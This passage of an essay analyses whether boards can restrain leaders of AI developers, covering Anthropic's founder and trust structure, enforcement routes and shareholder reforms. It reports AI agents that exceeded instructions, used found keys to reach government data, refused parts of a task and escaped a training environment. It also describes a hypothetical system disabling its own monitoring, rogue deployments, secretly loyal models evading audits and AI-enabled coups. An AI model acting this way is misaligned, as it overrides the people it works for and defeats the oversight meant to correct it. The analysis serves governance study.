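General matters include electing the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, so the founders control those three seats and the trust controls the other four. Before the listing, preferred shareholders had their own seat, held by Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Her re-election now depends on the founders.

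The seven members of the founders' company are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They decide by majority how the company votes its share. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of them can therefore decide a general vote.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, owned only about 2% of the company before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. By Bebchuk and Kastiel's formula, he would gain from a decision that cost Anthropic up to $50 for each dollar of private benefit he received. He would bear little of the financial loss from either caution or recklessness, but unlike Zuckerberg, he needs three other people to agree.

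If the founders can't reach a majority, their votes are generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). This could happen if one founder left and the other six split evenly. If 60% of the Class A votes then favoured a proposal, 60% of the founders' votes would too, and the proposal would pass just as it would without the founders' votes.

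Founder control can also end altogether. Once most of the co-founders have gone, the Class F share lapses and directors begin serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The trust would keep its majority of seats. But the founders may name ranked successors in confidence, Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*. Investors therefore can't know who might one day help cast the deciding votes.

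### When founders and employees can override the trust

The trust can't always freely choose one of its four directors, called the "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or tries to remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. This account comes from 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report.

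Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust's choice. Anthropic can put a top executive on that committee because the trust elects most of the board, which makes Anthropic a controlled company.

Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if they act together with the employees. The founders' 50.1% of the general vote alone is not enough because it doesn't cover the trust's seats. Employees presumably take part through their Class E shares, which exclude the co-founders and have no other obvious purpose.

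Earlier versions of the structure instead had "failsafe" provisions that let large enough majorities of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Investors who wanted faster growth might have used these provisions to remove the trust as an obstacle. An override that needs employees is harder for outside investors to use but easier for the chief executive, who works with those employees and can appeal to them directly.

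One argument for an override is that the trustees are few and choose their own successors, and nobody could otherwise stop them if they became incompetent or fell under someone else's influence. Employees also know more about Anthropic's models than most shareholders do, but they own stock too and might have a lot of money at stake in a dispute over a very profitable release.

### If Anthropic's chief executive refused to stop a release

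If the trustees and their directors wanted to stop a profitable release and Dario Amodei refused, the trust couldn't order him to stop. Popular AI notes that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but under the terms in the prospectus it would have to act through the directors it elects.

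In October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust fills both of their seats. They could bring the dispute to the full board, but it isn't clear from the prospectus who has the final say on a particular release. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board.

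The outcome would then depend on who held the seats. In late October, one of the trust's four seats was empty, and Narasimhan, Liddell and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, held the others. If those three voted to stop the release and Razavi sided with the two Amodeis, the motion would fail on a three-to-three tie. According to loops, the chief executive could break ties before the listing, but he wouldn't need that power to defeat such a motion.

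The trust could win only by filling the empty seat with someone who agreed with it. If the empty seat were the designated seat, the nominating committee could object and send the choice to the employees. If it were one of the other three, the trust could act alone, and its directors would have a four-to-three majority. They could then order Amodei to stop the release or replace him as chief executive. The founders couldn't vote these directors out, but they could ask the employees to join them in overruling the trust.

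At OpenAI in 2023, employees helped reverse the chief executive's dismissal by threatening to resign. Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote in some such disputes, which might produce a calmer result. An employee who agreed with the trustees could say so without leaving, and the founders would learn how much support they had. A vote might also show that almost everyone backed the chief executive, and the trustees would then lose without anyone resigning.

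Finding a director could take months, and the model might be on sale long before then. OpenAI's safety committee could act much sooner because it can halt a release directly. Anthropic's trustees have no seats on the company's board and no stake in its profits, so they would find it easier to oppose the chief executive in a long dispute. Neither company has overseers who can quickly stop a release and are also fully separate from its management.

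### Who chooses the trustees, and what do outsiders know?

Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thinks the founders' involvement could help preserve Anthropic's mission but also raises questions about the trustees' independence. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This keeps the founders and investors from picking later trustees, but a trustee who annoys the others may not stay long.

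In late October, the trust had four members and one vacancy. Its chair was Neil Shah, a global health specialist. The other members were Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic says the trust has expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and the four members' careers fit that description better than Anthropic's, at least on AI safety.

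That matters less than it would at OpenAI, because the trustees' main task is to choose directors, not judge models. But somebody has to recognise a dangerous model before the trust can act, and neither member of the board's safety committee made his career in AI. Kolter and Christiano, the two independent voices at OpenAI's Foundation, both did.

Both companies have kept important documents private. The agreement that governs Anthropic's trust was unpublished in early October 2026, shortly before the company released its prospectus. At OpenAI, the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right was unpublished in September, and the company had not explained which decisions count as "safety and security". A narrow definition could exclude, for example, the choice of military customers. OpenAI must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain recommends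 that the report cover these gaps.

### The drift toward profit

A company can gradually lose its public mission even if nobody decides to abandon it. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called this "amoral drift". Suppose a company's shares trade at $80 because it refuses a profitable but harmful line of business, and a bidder who would enter that business offers $100. Someone with 1,000 shares would earn an extra $20,000 by selling, and refusing would hardly affect whether the bid succeeds. Most shareholders may therefore sell, including many who would have voted against the harmful business.

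*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic and doubts that their unusual structures can resist it. No bidder could take over either company without the consent of those who control it. But both need money, computing power and skilled staff, and they can get more of each by promising higher profits.

OpenAI's move from charity to capped profits to ordinary shares with no cap fits the argument well. Its safety rules may be loosening too. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to stop further development of any model that reached the most dangerous level of certain abilities. In May 2026, it published a second, narrower framework to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain points out that the second framework omits this promise and applies mainly to models OpenAI releases,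 yet it is the one OpenAI can be penalized for breaching under California's law.

Some evidence also points against steady drift. The attorneys general got OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to the charity's mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal. In August 2026, when one of its models approached the most dangerous level of hacking ability, OpenAI paused some training and testing and said it would strengthen its safeguards. It restarted its largest training run later that month.

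Anthropic relies on founder control to resist investor pressure. In its prospectus, it describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns Class A buyers that they can't change the result of a vote. The Class F share protects the company from shareholders who want it to take more risks, but not from the founders' own interest in growth. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters reported before the listing, a 2% stake would be worth $30 billion.

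Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a sign that the founders feel this pull. He thinks it plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Companies write prospectuses for investors, so a reassuring tone is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do in a crisis. He also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow frontier model development on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. If the founders, most employees and most directors share that view, none of them has a reason to start the procedures that could overrule the chief executive.

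## Could a board restrain leaders who control a decisive technology?

A decisive technology would let its holder overpower rivals, and possibly governments, economically or militarily. No AI developer is known to have one. If a developer built one, its board would have to restrain the chief executive with legal powers designed for ordinary companies.

Any check on a company's leaders depends on four conditions:

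- the overseers find out what is happening in time;
- they are willing to act;
- they have the legal power to act;
- the people who must carry out their orders obey.

OpenAI's directors failed on the last condition, obedience, in 2023. If each of the four conditions had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the check would work about 66% of the time. If the chance of obedience fell to 20% and the others stayed at 90%, the check would work about 15% of the time. But the conditions affect each other, since directors who expect people to ignore them have less reason to act.

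### Finding out in time

Directors can put a model's release on their agenda because it has a date, but developers use new models internally before then to write code, run experiments and help build the next models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of this internal use, warns that companies could acquire abilities traditionally associated with states, such as advanced cyberweapons, without democratic checks. A board that reviews only releases could miss that its own company had acquired such abilities.

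In 2026, even managers sometimes learned late what their own systems had done. OpenAI found out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents found developer keys and used them to reach Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. Other agents exceeded their instructions by taking public information from the SEC and posting it elsewhere online. According to the investing platform Webull, Anthropic had a smaller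 lapse, in which some Claude agents refused parts of a task and staff noticed only in a manual review three days later. Directors usually depend on managers for such news, so they would have heard even later.

The evaluation group METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. A board can't stop agents that nobody knows are running, although a few hidden agents would fall far short of taking over a company.

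Overseers also have to judge the evidence they are given, and few part-time directors would have spotted the two problems METR (2026) identified in a February report by Anthropic. The report assessed the risk from AI that automates research, partly by surveying Anthropic's staff. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

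AI can also make oversight easier. At OpenAI, automated detectors now inspect the internal activity of the most capable models and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. But the alerts go to OpenAI's safety, security and research teams, who work for the chief executive. A board could receive the same alerts within the hour if it had arranged to.

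### Willingness to stop when a rival may not

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. If a developer expected a new model to bring in $4 billion a month, the delay would cost about $12 billion in revenue, while most of the bills for computing power would still fall due. Directors who first see that figure during a safety dispute may let the launch go ahead out of fear.

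Directors may also believe that stopping would achieve nothing because a competitor would carry on. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* relays the argument that OpenAI would risk being "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down alone.

The strength of this argument depends on how the risks combine. Suppose two developers are each building a system with a 2% chance of causing a disaster. If the systems can cause disasters independently, running both creates a risk of almost 4%, and one developer can roughly halve it by stopping, even if the other continues. Accidents like the Hugging Face attack are independent in this way. But if the first system finished will decide what happens to everyone else, only that system's risk matters. If one developer stops, the other finishes first, and the risk stays at 2%, or rises if the remaining developer is less careful.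 Leaders will therefore find the argument for continuing more persuasive the more decisive they think the technology is.

Anthropic's safety policy allows a version of this argument. Sharma explains that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, normally have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. But if Anthropic's case for proceeding relies heavily on the claim that its systems add little to the danger other developers already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. They can then restrain the executives, provided that they don't simply accept the same claim.

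Developers have shown some willingness to slow down. OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks that summer, paused training again in September, and said it expected to do so again. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether.

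OpenAI's management publicly supported these pauses, so they don't show whether its directors would impose one on a chief executive who refused. According to eWeek, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, said it is "always hard to tell from the outside if a lab is sincere" about pausing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

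More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a letter that summer urging industry and government to pace frontier development jointly. A cautious director may have more allies inside the company than OpenAI's directors had in 2023. But the signatories called for a joint slowdown, which no single board can order.

### Legal power depends on the state

When a chief executive defies the board, the directors can ask a court for an order. A judge can fine or jail someone who disobeys it. Fines may not deter a leader who expects to control a technology worth trillions of dollars, and a jail sentence works only if officers can make the arrest.

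The law also limits who can sue to enforce the terms of Anthropic's trust. Sharma reports that outside shareholders must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake until the case ends. Amazon and Google each own more than 10% of the company, but their non-voting shares presumably don't count. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company have separate rights to sue.

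Courts may also be too slow. According to METR's measurements, cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during a year-long lawsuit. Musk's case against OpenAI took about two years to reach trial. Judges can issue temporary orders within days, but they need evidence, and the chief executive may control most of it.

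The government might not want to intervene. OpenAI told the Trump administration about the Astra delay voluntarily, according to a White House official quoted by Axios. In September, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. Judges don't need the president's approval to enforce corporate law, but a board that wanted officials to shut down a data centre quickly would need those officials to cooperate.

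*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on civilian control of armed forces, raises the further problem that AI can make a state more capable while making its leaders dependent on the companies that supply it. If a government used one developer's models to defend its networks against hackers, it would leave itself exposed by ordering those models switched off. The developer's chief executive could point this out without making any threat.

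### Who obeys when AI does most of the work?

OpenAI could not have continued in 2023 without the employees who threatened to leave. Human staff now do a smaller share of the work at frontier developers. Anthropic told the SEC that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as the average for 2024.

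Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% six months earlier. Anthropic has also compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

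These figures come from a company that was preparing to sell shares, and they don't directly measure how many employees it could do without. More code doesn't mean proportionally more progress, because experiments still take time and computing power. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says AI can't yet design and build its own successor without people. But it describes a possible future in which 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more, according to The Decoder. A chief executive who needed 60% of the staff to stay in 2023 might then need only 1%.

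Replacing staff with AI also weakens their power to protect a chief executive. If OpenAI's directors had been able to run the company with 100 people and a large number of AI agents, a walkout would have been a much smaller threat to them. Power would therefore shift to whoever can give the AI systems orders. In most companies that is likely to be the chief executive rather than the board, because the chief executive appoints the people who hold the passwords and run the computers.

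The AI systems might also refuse orders. Tom Davidson of Forethought, an AI strategy research institute, said on a Future of Life Institute podcast that developers could train systems to follow the law and company rules rather than whatever the chief executive wants. Such systems might report a chief executive who ignored the board, but the company's leaders decide how to train them.

A board's order to stop a model also has to be technically possible to carry out. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on September 20 an internal research model at OpenAI got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filters, and that an automatic shut-off failed. In such a case, even a chief executive who wanted to obey the board might be unable to stop the model immediately.

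### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extend the problem of obedience to coups in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report that Forethought published in April 2025. People who try to seize power usually need many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse or warn the authorities. The report argues that AI could remove this protection by doing their work, and it identifies three risk factors that could all arise inside an AI developer.

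A leader could carry out a plan with fewer people by replacing employees with AI systems that obey only that leader. If a plan needs 500 people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody exposes it is below 1%. If it needs only five people, that chance is about 95%. This assumes that the AI systems won't report the plan.

Someone could give an AI system a hidden loyalty by training it to serve one person secretly while appearing to serve everyone. If the developer then sold the system to the armed forces or used it to build later models, the loyalty could spread. According to a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), foreign adversaries or officials might plant such loyalties, but leaders within AI projects pose the greatest risk.

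A few people might have sole use of an AI system that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model and gradually use it for their own ends.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports a test of the second of these ideas, using models of three sizes that researchers had trained to be secretly loyal. Auditors questioned the models without looking at their internal workings. They did better once they knew whom a model might be serving, but still usually failed to detect the loyalty. Inspecting the training data reliably revealed the planted examples. Outsiders could therefore catch a hidden loyalty if they saw all the data, but a chief executive who had planted it would have a strong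 reason to withhold the data.

These experiments show that hidden loyalties are possible, but they are not evidence that any company has created one. Political scientists usually define a coup as an attempt by people within the state to remove its leader, so a chief executive acting alone would not be staging one by that definition. The executive would need allies in government, or enough force to overcome it. *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, discusses the argument at length.

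A leader who relied on AI alone would also be taking a personal risk. Without human staff to watch the AI, the leader would have no protection if it turned out to have aims of its own. That should deter a cautious leader, though perhaps not one who is convinced the AI is loyal.

### Why leaders would still need other people

The best reply to the coup argument is that a developer depends on many people outside its own staff. Anthropic, for instance, needs money from customers and investors to pay for the computing power it has committed to buy. A chief executive who defied the board and the courts would soon have trouble borrowing money or selling to large companies.

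If a chip supplier stopped deliveries, the pressure on a developer would take a long time to work, because the developer could keep using the chips it already had. Cutting off electricity or access to rented computers would work within minutes. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from other companies, which could in principle cut them off. Meta, Google and SpaceX own large data centres, so their leaders are less exposed to this pressure.

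Competitors also limit what a leader can do. The AI education company SmarterX cites an expectation that freely available models will take six to 12 months to match OpenAI's latest. A government threatened by one developer could also ask another for help. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* warns that dividing power works only if no single coalition can block every route to recovery. A state that bought from three developers would gain little if all three ran their models in the same company's data centres.

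Governments have the most direct power. Data centres are large, stay in one place and need a lot of electricity, so officials can find them and shut them down. It is less clear whether officials have the legal authority to do so. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. According to Rep. Lieu's office, members of Congress have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which could settle part of the question.

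These replies are convincing for today's AI, but they assume that governments and suppliers oppose the leader. Davidson and his co-authors also worry about a head of government who uses AI to seize power. A president who wanted a developer's help to stay in office would not shut down its data centres.

### An illustration: the chief executive who delays

In a hypothetical case, a private developer has nine directors and no controlling shareholder. It uses an unreleased system that makes its research four times as fast. On Monday, the head of safety tells the board that the system has switched off part of its own monitoring. The directors vote six to three to stop the system.

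The chief executive agrees to stop but asks for three weeks to finish the current training run, because an abrupt stop would waste $500 million. The request may be sincere. But at four times its usual speed, the company would make about 12 weeks of ordinary progress in that time, and the next version of the system might be harder to stop. The directors can't easily check the claim, because the engineers who could check it work for the chief executive.

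Suppose the board dismisses the chief executive while the system is still running, and the chief executive says the vote was invalid. The five engineers who control access to the system must then decide whose orders to follow. The board also asks the company's cloud supplier to suspend the company's account. The supplier must work out who speaks for its customer, and it would lose revenue if it suspended the account.

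If the company is incorporated in Delaware, the directors can ask the Court of Chancery to decide who is chief executive. The court has a fast procedure for such disputes, but a full decision may still take weeks. In the meantime, a judge could order the company to keep the system switched off. If the chief executive ignored that order, the directors would need law enforcement officers to enforce it at the data centre.

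The table gives a rough judgement of how well each way of enforcing the board's order would work as AI becomes more capable.

| Route | Staff still direct most of the research | AI and a few people can run the company | The leader could resist the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissing the chief executive | Works if staff accept a successor | Works if the successor gets control of the systems | Fails |
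| Staff refusal | Strong | Weak, except among the few with access | Fails |
| Cloud supplier cuts off computing | Strong if the company rents its computers | Strong if the company rents its computers | Doubtful |
| Court order | Works, but slowly | Works if officers can enforce it in time | Fails |
| Government shuts down data centres | Strong | Strong, if the government is willing | Doubtful |

By its own figures, Anthropic is still in the first column but moving towards the second. At that stage, the board's best hope is to have agreed in advance with the engineers and the cloud supplier on whose orders they will follow. If the board first contacts them during the dispute, it will be competing with the chief executive to persuade them.

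A board would find it harder to restrain the leader of a controlled company, where one shareholder holds most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg could use his votes to replace Meta's directors, and SpaceX's board could not dismiss Elon Musk at all.

### A lead of months and a decisive advantage

The last column of the table requires much more than having the best model. Suppose a developer is *L* months ahead of its nearest rival when its AI begins to multiply the speed of its research by *s*. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader will have made this much further progress, measured in months at the old speed:

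gain = *s* × *L*

If a company has a six-month lead and its research runs twice as fast, it makes 12 months of progress in that time. If its research runs ten times as fast, it makes five years of progress. The rival's research then speeds up too, unless the leading company has found a way to prevent it.

How large *s* could become is uncertain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress would double if AI made researchers work about five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would require roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about 40-fold if that gain was fourfold. If Redwood is right, a modest further improvement could turn a lead of months into one of a year or more.

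Even a lead of several years might not let a company overpower a state. The United States alone had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and still couldn't dictate terms to the Soviet Union. A developer would also have to turn its lead into weapons, factories or control of other people's networks, and much of that work would be slow and visible. Cyberattacks are the most worrying exception because they need little besides software and computers.

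Experts disagree widely about whether anyone will gain a decisive advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sorts their views into three camps. One expects the first developer of sufficiently advanced AI to be able to overpower its opponents. Another expects humanity to lose control of such a system, whoever builds it. The third expects AI to automate much human work but transform civilisation less completely.

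Forecasts of faster research give some indirect evidence about whether one company could overpower a government. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, just over half of those asked saw at least an even chance that AI could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years of taking over nearly all research. Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) estimated that if AI fully automates AI research, there is about a 60% chance of more than three years' progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress. Both forecasts concern the speed of research, so the chance of a company overpowering a government must be lower, perhaps much lower.

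However, a chief executive doesn't need a decisive advantage to defy the board. It may be enough to keep the loyalty of a few engineers and a cloud supplier until the disputed system has finished its work, whereas a leader defying a government would have to withstand its police and armed forces.

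## Which reforms would strengthen the checks, and for whom?

Most proposals for restraining founders would give other shareholders more power. That should help investors who fear that a founder will waste or take their money. People who own no shares would benefit only if shareholders used this power against AI projects that are profitable but dangerous.

### Would shareholders hold back a dangerous project?

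Open MIC, a nonprofit that works with investors in technology companies, thinks reforms to multi-class shares would strengthen the checks on AI companies. Open MIC's *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* (2026) argues that social media founders did real harm because investors could not oversee them, and that AI is too important to leave to "founder kings".

James McRitchie's economic argument against Meta also supports this view. He argued that diversified investors lose money when one company harms the others they own. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $20 billion but help criminals carry out cyberattacks that cost other listed companies $30 billion. A fund with 1% of every company would gain $200 million on the developer but lose $300 million on the rest, so it would have a reason to oppose the release. A founder who owned 13.5% of the developer and nothing else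 would gain $2.7 billion and have a reason to go ahead. McRitchie lost in court, but shareholders can still consider such losses when they vote.

But the fund loses money only from harm to companies it owns. If $25 billion of the damage fell on households, public hospitals and governments instead, the same fund would come out $150 million ahead. The fund would also share in any benefits to other companies. If the model made them $40 billion more valuable, the fund might push a reluctant founder to release it sooner.

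Votes on AI proposals give little sign that diversified investors want to slow AI companies down. Average support at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta was below 10% in both 2025 and 2026, according to Glass Lewis. Founders' super-voting shares lower the figures at Alphabet and Meta, but a proposal put to all three companies in 2026 allows a fairer comparison. It asked each company to explain how it would meet its climate commitments despite AI's growing demand for energy (Insurance Journal, 2026). It received 7.4% of the vote at Alphabet, 6.9% at Meta and 18.4% at Amazon, which has no super-voting shares. Excluding those shares, support was an estimated 22.6% at Alphabet, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, and about 22% at Meta by the same method. Roughly a fifth of independent votes therefore supported the proposal at each company, and it would have failed by a wide margin even if the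 super-voting shares had not been counted.

The National Legal and Policy Center's request for a report on AI data use did better, winning about a third of independent votes at Meta in both 2025 and 2026. It won slightly more at Alphabet in 2026, where its overall support had barely changed from the year before. The report would cover risks to the company's operations and finances as well as to the public, which may explain the proposal's appeal. A request for a report on AI and water use won under 5% of independent votes at Alphabet. At IBM, which has one class of shares, an AI proposal got 2.4%, according to Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026).

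Shareholders can also ask for more investment in AI. In November 2025, a Tesla shareholder proposed that the company invest in xAI, which Musk also ran. More votes were cast for the proposal than against it, though many shareholders abstained. Tesla announced a $2 billion investment in early 2026.

None of these proposals asked a company to delay a dangerous model, and investors might vote differently if a disaster threatened their whole portfolio. But most investors have declined even to ask for reports, while voting heavily for equal voting rights at Meta and Alphabet. They seem to want more power mainly to protect their returns. Giving it to them could restrain a dangerous project if it were unprofitable, but might speed it up if it were lucrative.

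### Sunset clauses

How much a founder would lose when a sunset clause ended super-voting rights depends on how many shares the founder owns.

| Company | Leaders' votes in 2026 | Their votes if every share had one |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (Zuckerberg) | 60.8% | 13.5% |
| Alphabet (Page and Brin) | 52.7% | About 12% |
| SpaceX (Musk) | 82.4% | About 46% |

Musk's 46% includes the 1.3 billion shares he can vote but has not yet earned. Since many shareholders don't vote, he would probably still win most contests. A sunset clause at SpaceX would also have to end the ten-vote class's separate rights to elect most of the board and to decide whether Musk keeps his posts.

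The Council of Institutional Investors, which asked SpaceX for a seven-year limit, would allow an extension if each class of shares voted for it. The limits that recent technology companies have chosen vary widely. Cooley lists seven years at the marketing company Klaviyo, ten at the data-security company Rubrik, 15 at the software company ServiceTitan and 20 at the medical-data company Tempus AI.

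Research on company age gives some support to a time limit on dual-class shares. The valuation premium that Cremers and colleagues found lasted about six years after listing. Kim and colleagues found that when companies up to 12 years old announced a switch to dual-class shares, their share prices rose by an average of 2.9% relative to the market. At older companies the reaction was 3.5 percentage points lower, or slightly negative. When companies announced a return to equal votes, the reaction was 5.2 percentage points better at older companies than at younger ones.

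Fisch and Solomon (2019), in *The Problem of Sunsets*, object to ending a founder's control on a fixed date, because nobody can know at the time of listing when the founder will stop being useful. The approaching date also creates a perverse incentive, since a founder with one year of control left might rush through a deal that benefits them personally. Fisch and Solomon doubt that a shareholder vote on extending the founder's control would solve the problem, because the institutional investors who would decide the vote may not have good incentives either.

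Sunset clauses may also lead founders to put in less effort, because they expect to lose control. Kim and colleagues found that a return to equal votes reduced the relative value of companies without a sunset clause, but had no discernible effect on companies with one. They suggest that the clause had already weakened the founder's incentives, so there was less value to lose. Another explanation is that investors had known about the clause for years and had already allowed for it in the share price.

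A clause that ends super-voting rights when the founder's stake falls below a threshold deals more directly with Bebchuk and Kastiel's concern about controllers who own only a small minority of shares. Cooley reports thresholds from 33% of all shares at the beauty company Oddity to 5% at the shopping-rewards company Ibotta. Such clauses have ended super-voting rights at Yelp, MongoDB, Twilio and several other companies. At Meta, a 20% threshold would have ended Zuckerberg's majority, but an 8% threshold like Reddit's would not have. However, a founder close to the threshold has a reason to stop selling shares, even if the company would be better off under someone else.

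A third kind of clause ends super-voting rights when the founder dies, becomes incapacitated or leaves. Fisch and Solomon prefer clauses tied to events like these, though they think there is too little evidence to make any sunset clause compulsory. A departure clause at Alphabet could have ended Page and Brin's control in 2019, when they gave up their executive jobs. But it would not restrain a founder who stays and makes reckless decisions.

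Outside shareholders can't add any of these clauses to a controlled company's charter without the controller's consent. They have to get them before the company lists, or persuade stock exchanges or Congress to require them. The Council has petitioned the NYSE and Nasdaq for such a requirement and has drafted a federal bill. An exchange that agreed would risk losing listings to its competitor.

At Anthropic, a time limit on the founders' special share would let public shareholders choose three directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep the other four seats. Investors who want faster growth would gain influence, and the trust's mission might lose some protection.

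### Directors whom independent shareholders elect

Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani proposed in 2017 letting independent shareholders elect, or at least reject, some of a controlled company's independent directors. Controllers could then no longer remove those directors for being troublesome.

Other countries already do something similar. Italian law reserves at least one seat on a listed company's board for a candidate from a minority slate. In 2014, Britain began requiring independent directors at controlled companies to win a separate vote of independent shareholders. But if a director lost that vote, the company could hold another a few months later in which the controller's shares also counted.

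The 2026 votes suggest that such a rule would remove few directors. At Meta, John Elkann would have lost his seat, but Marc Andreessen would have kept his easily, despite his 2016 texts to Zuckerberg. At Alphabet, all ten directors would have kept their seats. John Hennessy came closest to losing his, with an estimated 53.8% of the vote excluding super-voting shares.

Delaware's Senate Bill 21 lets a committee of two directors protect a deal between a company and its controller from challenge. If independent shareholders had to elect those two directors, the committee would have less reason to please the controller. But a director who represented investors would not necessarily oppose a dangerous model that made them money, and the controller's directors could outvote a director who did oppose it.

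### Index rules

Snap's sale of non-voting shares in March 2017 led investors to seek help from index providers, which decide what index funds must buy. That July, S&P barred companies with more than one class of shares from joining its main American indices, including the S&P 500. Existing members, such as Facebook and Google, could stay. FTSE Russell began to require that public investors hold at least 5% of a company's votes. MSCI, the third large provider, consulted investors for 18 months and then decided not to exclude any companies.

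S&P's index ban failed to stop dual-class listings. In *Regulation by Indexation?*, Winden (2024) counted more than 140 companies, including Airbnb, that went public with unequal voting rights while it was in force. S&P dropped the ban in April 2023 (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2023), and Airbnb joined the S&P 500 that September. Winden points to research suggesting that joining the index no longer raises a company's share price for long, so founders had little to lose by staying out.

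Hirst and Kastiel (2019), in *Corporate Governance by Index Exclusion*, identify another weakness, which is that all shareholders bear the cost of exclusion while only insiders enjoy the benefits of control. They still thought the index bans had a small effect, since no company had sold non-voting shares in an initial public offering since Snap did, and more companies were adopting sunset clauses. Unequal voting rights have since become much more common, so any such effect did not last.

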